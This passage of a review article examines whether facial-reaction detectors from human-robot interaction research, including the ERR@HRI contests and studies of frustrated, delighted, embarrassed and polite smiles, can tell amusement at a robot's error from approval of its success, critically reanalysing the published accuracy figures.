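An ordinary camera loses a face when the person turns away, so the viewers also wore a neckband with two infrared cameras pointing up at the chin and cheeks. The researchers reconstructed the whole face from this view in four steps:

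1. They trained a neural network on neckband recordings of 13 people from an earlier study.
2. Each viewer spent about five minutes copying expressions and head movements in front of an iPhone, whose depth camera measured the face directly.
3. The researchers used these measurements to adjust the network until it could turn a neckband image into 52 values for facial movements and three for the angle of the head.
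4. They applied the network to the neckband images from the video session, which came 12 times a second, and passed the results to an error detector.

The facial values were off by an average of 34 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The neckband's inventors consider faces with errors below 40 visually similar to the real face. But most of the 52 movements are probably near zero at any moment, so a low average could hide larger errors in the few that make up a smile. The researchers left out five people, mostly because of badly adjusted cameras or large earrings that swung into view.

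They compared the neckband with a webcam, using each in two ways. One detector worked from measured facial movements, which came from OpenFace in the webcam's case, and another worked directly from the images:

| What the detector received | Accuracy with new people | Accuracy with a familiar person |
|---|---|---|
| Neckband, reconstructed face | 65.8% | 84.7% |
| Webcam, OpenFace measurements | 60.6% | 78.8% |
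| Neckband images | 53.0% | not tested |
| Webcam images | 51.5% | not tested |

About 58% of the frames were labeled "neutral", so a program that gave every frame that label would have beaten both image-based detectors and come within three points of the OpenFace one. The two better detectors look more useful when both labels count equally. The neckband then scores 66.7% and OpenFace 63.2%, while guessing scores 50%. But this weighting also narrows the neckband's lead to 3.5 points, which is less than the five to seven points by which each detector's score varied between test groups. All these figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used test accuracy to choose which models to report.

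The results look much better for detectors trained and tested on the same person. Each learned from a random 5% of that person's data and then classified the rest. That 5% is only about 15 seconds of footage, but it would include around six frames from every video. Most test frames would then be within a second or two of a training frame with the same label, so a detector could score well by recognising how the person was sitting during a particular video. Liu reports an even higher average, 93.5%, for detectors trained on single participants in the experiment with a robot that failed several times in a row.

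Personal training would also be difficult in practice. The 15 seconds came from a session in which the researchers knew when each of 20 failures happened. A household robot would need a similar set of known failures, and its owner would have to watch them.

### What happened to smiles and laughs

The researchers labelled all of each control video "neutral". From each failure video, they used only the six seconds or so after the failure, which they labelled "error". They had no label for success or approval, so if a viewer smiled because a robot in a control video did something well, the detector was trained to treat that smile as neutral.

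The paper's opening mentions a laugh and a raised eyebrow as cues that people read in bystanders. But the researchers didn't code laughter, and the detectors received no sound. People who laughed at the falling robot, winced at it or showed no expression all supplied examples of the same category.

Laughter may have been rare in these recordings anyway, because the researcher left the room before the videos began. In the 201 videos of robot bartenders and other robots, people hardly ever laughed aloud when they couldn't see the experimenter.

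### A contest about a well-being coach

The organisers of the ERR@HRI contests give every team the same training recordings, then score the teams' detectors on people whose labels they have withheld. In *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge*, Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues (2024) used recordings of a robot that led employees through positive psychology exercises at their workplace over four weeks. The data cover 23 people and 89 sessions, totalling nearly 12 hours.

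Two annotators marked when the robot made a mistake, such as interrupting, not responding or saying something inappropriate. They separately marked "user awkwardness", when the person looked confused, uncertain, distressed or uncomfortable. An "interaction rupture" meant either or both. An uneasy smile might count as awkwardness, but there was no label for a delighted one.

Because the labels cover each whole session, they can be used to calculate how often people looked awkward when the robot wasn't making a mistake, although Spitale and colleagues don't do this. Robot mistakes filled 6,719 seconds, awkwardness filled 7,057, and ruptures filled 11,417. Mistakes and awkwardness must therefore have overlapped for 2,359 seconds. People looked awkward 35% of the time when the robot was making a mistake and 14% of the remaining time, so observing awkwardness multiplied the odds that the robot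 was making a mistake by about 2.6.

The association is real, but two-thirds of the awkward time fell outside any marked mistake. Some of that time may have come just after a mistake. The annotators could also see and hear the robot, which may have influenced what they marked as awkward.

The teams received numbers describing the face, voice and posture, but no video or transcript. Spitale and colleagues had extracted the numbers from a camera at the side, which is a poor angle for measuring a smile.

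They ranked entries by combining accuracy with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers (here on a scale from 0 to 1). Two of the three teams that submitted entries have published their test scores. Janssens, Verhelst and De Coster (2024), in *Predicting Errors and Failures in Human-Robot Interaction from Multi-Modal Temporal Data*, describe several detectors, and Pramanick and Rossi (2024), in *PRISCA at ERR@HRI 2024*, describe the entry that came third. These are the scores for detecting robot mistakes, with a program that does nothing added for comparison:

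| Detector | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no mistake" | 83% | 0.45 |
| Organisers' baseline | 71% | 0.54 |
| Janssens and colleagues, most accurate version | 82% | 0.46 |
| Janssens and colleagues, best version overall | 80% | 0.52 |
| Pramanick and Rossi | 82% | 0.46 |

The two detectors with 82% accuracy barely differ from the program that does nothing. Janssens and colleagues report that theirs output "no mistake" nearly all the time. On practice recordings, Pramanick and Rossi's detected only 2% of the frames that contained a mistake.

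Janssens and colleagues tried to correct this by making missed mistakes count for more during training. The F1 score for mistakes alone rose from 0.09 to 0.30 on the practice recordings, while accuracy fell to 45%. An F1 score of 0.30 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.28 that a program would get by always answering "mistake", if mistakes fill 16% of the time.

The winning entry, described in *A Time Series Classification Pipeline for Detecting Interaction Ruptures in HRI*, relied heavily on data about who was speaking when, and it performed worse with posture data. This suggests that it was partly detecting the robot's mistakes directly, since an interruption or a long silence changes the pattern of turns whether or not the person reacts. This is a sensible way to find such mistakes, but it wouldn't help a robot identify why someone laughed at one.

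### Reactions to language-model robots

The 2025 contest used the conversations that Cao and colleagues had annotated for moments when the robot departed from its design and, separately, for moments when users interrupted to correct it. In these recordings, 42 people talked to a social robot or a voice assistant, both based on large language models, to do things such as plan a day in Edinburgh or discuss capital punishment. This time the features included a numerical summary of the words.

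The coders also marked any observable reaction to a departure from the design, and teams could use this label in training. It is the only label in the first two contests that identifies a reaction to a particular robot action. But it covers only reactions to errors, so the coders did not use it to mark a smile at a good suggestion for Edinburgh. It also does not distinguish a laugh from a groan.

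Cao and colleagues' baseline detector was 97% accurate at detecting corrective interruptions, but only about 3% of the three-second windows contained one, so a program that never reported any would have been just as accurate. The detector's AUC of 0.70 is better evidence that it had learned something. For departures from the design, the AUC was 0.59.

A simulation of live use gives a clearer idea of how the baseline would behave in a robot:

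| What the detector looked for | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Departures from the robot's design | 34 of 86 | 163 |
| Corrective interruptions by the user | 9 of 31 | 97 |

The detection counts are calculated from the published percentages and F1 scores. The baseline raised about five false alarms for each departure it detected, and about 11 for each interruption it detected. The scoring was generous, because an alarm counted as correct if it overlapped with the error at all, with a second's leeway at either end. The team had also adjusted the detector after seeing its test results. Two teams beat the baseline, but Cao and colleagues don't give their scores.

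### Raw video, and a detector that nearly always answered "failure"

A third contest, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), gave teams raw video for the first time, so that detectors could use details that the earlier measurements might have lost. One task used the webcam recordings that had preceded *Why the face?*. The recordings showed 45 people watching up to 46 videos, 40 of which showed a failure. The detector had to classify, from a viewer's face, whether the video showed a failure.

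The baseline's F1 score was 0.892 for failures and 0.113 for control videos. With 283 failure clips and 43 control clips in the test, the published scores fit these results:

| Viewer was watching | Detector answered "failure" | Detector answered "control" |
|---|---|---|
| A failure | 259 | 24 |
| A control video | 39 | 4 |

When the detector labelled a clip a failure, it was right 87% of the time. But 87% of all the clips were failures, so the label carried no information, despite the high F1 score for failures.

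In the other task, 29 people watched videos of a robot or a person starting an action, each stopped before the outcome. They then predicted whether the action would end well or badly, and the detector had to infer this prediction from about two seconds of video of their faces. The label was the viewer's own judgement, which is closer to approval than any label in the earlier contests. But the viewers hadn't seen the outcome, so the task doesn't cover smiles at a success.

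The baseline's AUC for this task was 0.564. With 180 test clips from six people, the 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.65 even if every clip is independent, so the detector may have done no better than chance. All three teams that submitted valid entries beat the baseline in at least one task, but Parreira and colleagues don't report by how much.

### How a good score can leave smiles unexplained

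A better detector could avoid favouring one answer and still be no help with smiles. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector classifies 200 moments, half of which contain a robot error:

| What happened | Moments | Detector answers "error" | Detector answers "no error" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, no smile | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Error, amused smile | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| No error, no smile | 80 | 4 | 76 |
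| No error, approving smile | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| No error, smile at a friend or phone | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The detector is right 172 times, or 86% of the time, and is equally accurate on errors and error-free moments. This would have been a very good result in any of the contests. But it does well only when nobody is smiling, perhaps because it recognises frowns and stares. It outputs "error" for half of the 40 smiles and "no error" for the other half. A quarter of the smiles in each half are approving, so its output doesn't help to identify which smiles were approving.

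More training might help the model separate smiles at errors from other smiles. Even if it did this perfectly, it would label 20 smiles "no error", and only ten of them would be approving. A robot that treated all 20 as praise would be wrong half the time. Further training on the same labels couldn't fix this, because a smile of approval and a smile at a phone are both labeled "no error".

Real detectors may do better or worse with smiles than this invented one. The contests' overall scores don't show which, because the organisers don't publish separate scores for moments when people were smiling.

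The labels could also be wrong about approval when the robot has made an error. A user may like an answer that departs from the robot's design, and a smile at it would still count as a reaction to an error. To train a detector to recognize approval, researchers would need examples labelled with whether the person wanted the robot to carry on.

### Errors that nobody thought to program in

These detectors can be useful even without an understanding of why people smile, because people may react to errors that a robot misses. A robot that checks its own work usually needs a model of the task and a list of possible failures. It can then notice an empty gripper, but it may miss an error its designers never considered. The NAO that told people to throw blocks on the floor was running its program correctly, so no sensor would have reported a fault, but the people in front of it glanced around and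 laughed.

Bremers and colleagues are particularly interested in errors that the one making them doesn't recognise but others do. They cite a diary study of people's everyday slips in which 15.6% of the 527 classifiable errors were missed by the person who made them and noticed by someone else. They recommend combining people's reactions with the robot's task model, so the detector doesn't have to catch every error on its own.

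For this purpose, a laugh and a wince can have the same label. False alarms are a bigger problem, and in the pasta experiment people's reactions to success set off some of them. If an alarm only makes the robot pause and check, a few false alarms may be tolerable, but five for every real error probably wouldn't be.

It is also unclear how well one detector could work across many robots. Pramanick and Rossi question the current approach's assumptions that different people react similarly to the same failure and that a person stays equally expressive over a long period. The coach recordings, which follow the same people for four weeks, could help test the second assumption. The 2026 contest invited teams to train a detector on one of its collections and test it on the other, which would show whether the detector works in a new situation, but Parreira and colleagues report no results for this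 task.

Even if a detector worked in every setting, its alarms would only give a robot a reason to stop. A coffee robot could not treat the lack of an alarm as evidence that it had filled an order correctly, because a customer might grin at a cup of hot water without setting off the detector.

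## Telling frustrated smiles from delighted ones

The labels in the ERR@HRI contests did not distinguish between kinds of smiles. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012), in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, trained programs to tell frustrated smiles from delighted ones. Their participants sat alone with a computer rather than a robot, but researchers who study robot errors still cite the experiment. Giuliani and colleagues, for example, cited it when they suggested that frustration caused many of the smiles in their 201 videos.

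### A form designed to annoy

Hoque and colleagues told 27 graduate students that they were evaluating a web form. A large timer ran in the middle of the screen, next to an invented claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. The first attempt to submit the form produced an error message about the date format, which the form hadn't specified, and the second produced one about the "About Me" section being shorter than 500 characters. The students then faced nearly unreadable CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to block automated programs, and the computer rejected every answer. Finally, the computer prompted the students to look at the camera and explain why they had been slower than most people.

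To produce delight, the computer then played a video of a baby laughing uncontrollably and asked the student for a funny story from their past.

In a separate experiment, 15 employees of a large company described a frustrating experience and a delightful one to a computer character, which encouraged them to show each feeling. About 10% of the employees smiled when acting out frustration, compared with about 90% of the students, who were really frustrated.

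Five standard programs used faces and voices to sort the clips into frustration, delight and neutral. They averaged 82% on the acted clips but only 42% on the spontaneous ones, where answering "neutral" every time would have scored 38%. A program that does well on acted emotions may therefore be of little use in a robot.

The 90% figure comes from the clips in which students explained their failure to the camera, not from the time they spent filling in the form. Speaking to a camera can itself make people smile. In a pilot, many participants laughed with embarrassment or gave very short answers the first time they had to do it, so the researchers added a second, neutral warm-up question. They don't report how many students smiled while answering it, so we can't tell how much of the smiling in the later clips came from frustration.

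### How the smiles differed over time

To study timing, Hoque and colleagues used 34 other clips, which showed smiles while students filled in the form or watched the baby. The program worked in four steps:

1. Software gave each video frame a smile intensity from 0 to 100, based on the mouth, cheeks and eye region.
2. The program cut each smile into one-second pieces.
3. It described each piece by its average intensity, its peak relative to the peak of the whole smile, the share of its frames above the smile's overall average, and the gradient, which is how fast the intensity rose or fell.
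4. A classifier used these numbers to label the smile frustrated or delighted.

| | Filling in the form | Watching the baby |
|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 20 | 14 |
| Average length | 7.5 seconds | 13.8 seconds |
| Average intensity | 47 | 76 |

The gradient across the whole smile was the most useful measure. Some students' delighted smiles built gradually to a peak, while some students began complaining about the form with a big social smile and then hardly smiled again. Hoque and colleagues did not separately measure how quickly smiles appeared and how quickly they faded, so their results don't show which mattered more.

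The best classifier was 92% accurate, which corresponds to 31 or 32 of the 34 smiles. It received the one-second measurements in order, padded with zeros to 32 seconds, so the length of each smile was easy to read from its input. A version that received only averages over the whole smile, including the gradient, classified 29 correctly (85%), so keeping the order and length gained two or three smiles. With so few clips, the 95% interval around 31 correct runs from about 77% to 97%.

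Intensity alone could have done much of the work. If the intensities were normally distributed, the published averages and standard deviations would give

$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{76.3-47.4}{\sqrt{17.8^2+28.9^2}}\right)\approx 0.80$$

The same calculation for length gives about 0.73. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that a program could separate many of these smiles without tracking how they developed.

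Ten people also judged the 34 clips, without sound. They recognised 84% of the delighted smiles and 54% of the frustrated ones. Hoque and colleagues describe the second figure as below chance, because 59% of the clips showed frustration, but this comparison understates how well the judges did. They answered "delighted" for 84% of the delighted smiles and 46% of the frustrated ones, so that answer raised the odds that a smile was delighted by a factor of about 1.8. The judges could see some difference but answered "delighted" too often. Nine of the ten mistook one frustrated smile for a delighted one.

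The program had an advantage over the judges because it had trained on labelled smiles from the same two situations. The judges had to rely on their existing beliefs about frustrated people, and the acted clips suggest that many people expect a frustrated person not to smile.

### Would the difference survive a dropped box?

The two situations differed in more than how people felt. A funny video keeps giving people something to smile at, while an error message appears once and leaves them with more typing to do. One would therefore expect the video to produce longer smiles that build up slowly, whatever people felt. A robot dropping a box and a robot placing it correctly are both short events, so the difference in smile timing could be much smaller or disappear.

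The categories don't match either, because Hoque and colleagues produced "delight" with a funny video, which makes it close to amusement, and neither of their categories is approval. Someone who finds a dropped box hilarious may smile much as the students smiled at the baby. In the pasta experiment, faces took nearly 12 seconds to return to normal after the drop, which is closer to the length of the average delighted smile than the average frustrated one, although that figure covers all facial movement. A customer who smiles briefly and faintly at a correctly filled cup would look more like a frustrated student. The program could therefore label the amused person "delighted" and the satisfied one "frustrated", which would mislead a robot about whether it had done the task correctly.

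Closer analysis of the face may not show why a person is smiling. *More than just smiling*, a study of 22 positive emotions, found that amusement and sensory pleasure both involve Duchenne smiles, in which the cheeks rise along with the lip corners. Some programs use timing to separate spontaneous smiles from posed ones, but a person amused by a dropped cup and a person pleased with a full one both smile spontaneously. According to *Spontaneous vs. Posed smiles* (2016), spontaneous smiles last longer and appear and fade more slowly. *HadaSmileNet* (2025) also uses timing. It divides each smile into its rise, peak and fade, and calculates 75 measurements each for the eyes, lips and cheeks.

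Some of the "frustrated" smiles may have been amused, because the labels for the 34 clips describe what people were doing, not what they felt during each smile. An unreadable puzzle that rejects every answer can seem absurd, and three students worked out that the researchers had rigged the form.

A computer quiz gives another reason to doubt that frustration explains smiling at failure. Witchel, Claxton and colleagues (2023) filmed 44 people answering nine geography questions. People smiled about five times as much when the computer told them whether they were right as during the rest of the quiz, and they smiled more after wrong answers than after correct ones. People who got more answers wrong were more frustrated, but smiling correlated with ratings of engagement, not frustration. The University of Brighton (2018) quotes Witchel describing engagement as a "social fuel" for smiling, even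 when someone is alone with a computer.

People gave these ratings only once, after the whole quiz, so brief frustration could have caused a smile without affecting the rating. Witchel and colleagues also suspect that the quiz's wrong-answer sound may have set off smiles. Still, the result fits the pasta robot experiment, where people reacted visibly to successes as well as errors. People absorbed in a task may smile simply because they have learned the outcome.

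### Embarrassed smiles, and smiles meant to be polite

The participants gave the wrong answers in the quiz themselves, so they may have smiled out of embarrassment. *No smile like another* reviews evidence that people smile when embarrassed, partly to manage their feelings and partly to meet social expectations.

An embarrassed smile comes with other movements. The textbook chapter *Negative Self-Conscious Emotions* reproduces an example that the psychologist Dacher Keltner published in 1995. The person looks down from the first second, shifts their gaze and turns their head away at about two seconds, and smiles at about three seconds while trying to control the smile. A program that measured only the lips would miss the gaze and head movements, which are the most distinctive part. Gaze is still an imperfect clue around robots, because people also look away to share a joke with a companion.

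People may feel embarrassed around a robot because they blame themselves for its errors, as some of Laundrobot's participants seemed to, or because they have made a mistake themselves. Either way, an embarrassed smile does not mean that the robot did well.

Hladký, Cang and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the 'Kiss my Ass'-Smile*, asked people to explain smiles of this kind. Thirty people, mostly women, had a practice job interview with a virtual interviewer that criticised their clothes and told them other applicants had given better answers. Afterwards, each watched the recording with a researcher and explained every smile. They gave 364 reasons for 199 smiles:

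| What the smile was for | Share of reasons |
|---|---|
| Expressing a feeling, such as embarrassment, anger or amusement | 19% |
| Managing their own feelings or thoughts | 16% |
| Supporting the relationship with the interviewer | 27% |
| Changing the relationship, for example by showing contempt | 27% |
| Hiding what they felt | 10% |

Some participants said they had smiled to signal that they accepted the criticism, or to stay polite because they wanted the job. People can evidently smile at a machine to show acceptance without agreeing with it. This seems to conflict with the conclusion by Giuliani and colleagues that participants did not see the robot as a partner able to interpret smiles. But a job interview puts unusual pressure on people to be polite. The researcher also asked participants whether they had wanted to achieve something with each smile, which may have encouraged them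 to find a purpose for smiles that had none.

Hladký and colleagues then trained programs to infer these purposes from features such as raised cheeks, visible teeth, attempts to suppress the smile, averted gaze and self-touching. The program for smiles that hid a feeling was about 82% accurate, but always answering "no" would have been 79% accurate, because only 38 of the 183 smiles had that purpose. The program for smiles that supported the relationship was 57% accurate, the same as always answering "no". The features did not include timing, which the researchers recommend adding. The category for expressing a feeling combines amusement with embarrassment and anger, so even a program that identified this category perfectly could not pick out the amused smiles.

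### Classifying laughter by its purpose

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SMILE-Next*, sorted laughs from talk shows, films, sitcoms and conversations into three types. Mirthful laughter is spontaneous and joyful, polite laughter keeps a conversation going, and satirical laughter includes mocking and awkward laughs. The study did not involve robots.

The system turns each video into text, including the words spoken, the tone of voice, the facial action units and how the people know each other. A large language model then classifies the laugh from this text. The best version was 84% accurate on just over a hundred test clips. In a comparison using another model, accuracy was 76% with all the information and 54% with the words alone.

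One example shows a woman laughing during a conversation with a man who has been in prison. Two models that worked more directly from the video attributed the laugh to humour, while one given text descriptions attributed it to awkwardness. Information about the pair's relationship and about facial tension helped it reach that answer.

A coffee robot could supply similar information about its own actions, but these three types would not show whether it had made the coffee properly. A customer who laughs heartily when the robot drops a capsule and one who laughs with pleasure when it finally succeeds would both count as mirthful. The labels also came from online workers who watched the clips, not from the people who had laughed.

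Sorting laughter by what caused it would be more useful for a robot. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Laughter reveals how we use AI at home*, earlier researchers used categories such as reactions to technical errors and reactions to jokes. A robot that has just told a joke can reasonably interpret a laugh as success, but sorting by cause wouldn't help with errors the robot hadn't noticed.

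### The missing test

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tested whether a program could distinguish amusement at a robot's error from approval of its success. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist.

Among the work found, the closest study used recordings of a robot that presented paintings. Janssens and colleagues describe how a hidden operator controlled the robot, which sometimes replaced part of a sentence with other words or silence. Outside annotators labelled people's reactions positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers trained programs to predict the labels. Facial expressions, tone of voice and short responses made while listening were the best signs of negative feedback. But an annotator could label a grin at a garbled sentence "positive" because the person looked happy, even if that person thought the robot had made a mistake.

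Telling annotators what the robot did might not prevent this. Han and Gratch (2025), in *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition*, showed people videos of players learning the result of a game in which they could share a prize or try to steal it. Some observers saw only the face, some read only the result, and some had both. When the faces were very expressive, 82% of the judgements made with both were closer to those based on the face alone. Han and Gratch describe this with a weight $w$, which rises from 0.5 for the least expressive faces to 1 for the most expressive:

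$$P(e\mid c,f)\propto\frac{P(e\mid f)^{\,w}\,P(e\mid c)^{\,1-w}}{P(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the emotion, $f$ the face and $c$ the situation. In an invented example, a person's face alone suggests a 90% chance of pleasure and a dropped box alone suggests 20%, with pleasure and displeasure equally likely beforehand. At $w=0.5$ the combined estimate is 60%. At $w=1$ it is 90%, because only the face counts.

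Including the situation generally improved automatic estimates, but Han and Gratch were predicting what observers would perceive, not what players felt. Copying observers could be a mistake for a robot, because the harder someone laughed at a dropped box, the more the robot would rely on their face and the less on the fact that the box had been dropped.

A better test would ask the person who smiled whether the event was funny and, separately, whether the robot had done the right thing. *Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) shows why one question isn't enough. A robot that commented on its own mistake, with or without swearing, drew more laughter than one that stayed silent. People also rated it funnier (4.3 versus 3.2), but their ratings of its service did not differ significantly. About 22% of the people who met the silent robot failed to identify the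 mistake, which may explain some of the difference in laughter.

Some people might answer yes to both questions. In one of the public encounters Rudaz and Licoppe studied, a man asked a robot for a joke. The robot gave no answer, then told him how to make it stop dancing. The bystanders laughed together, and one described the robot's reply as "trolling" him. They had turned its odd behaviour into a joke that fitted the conversation, so they may have been amused by the reply and also happy for the robot to carry on.
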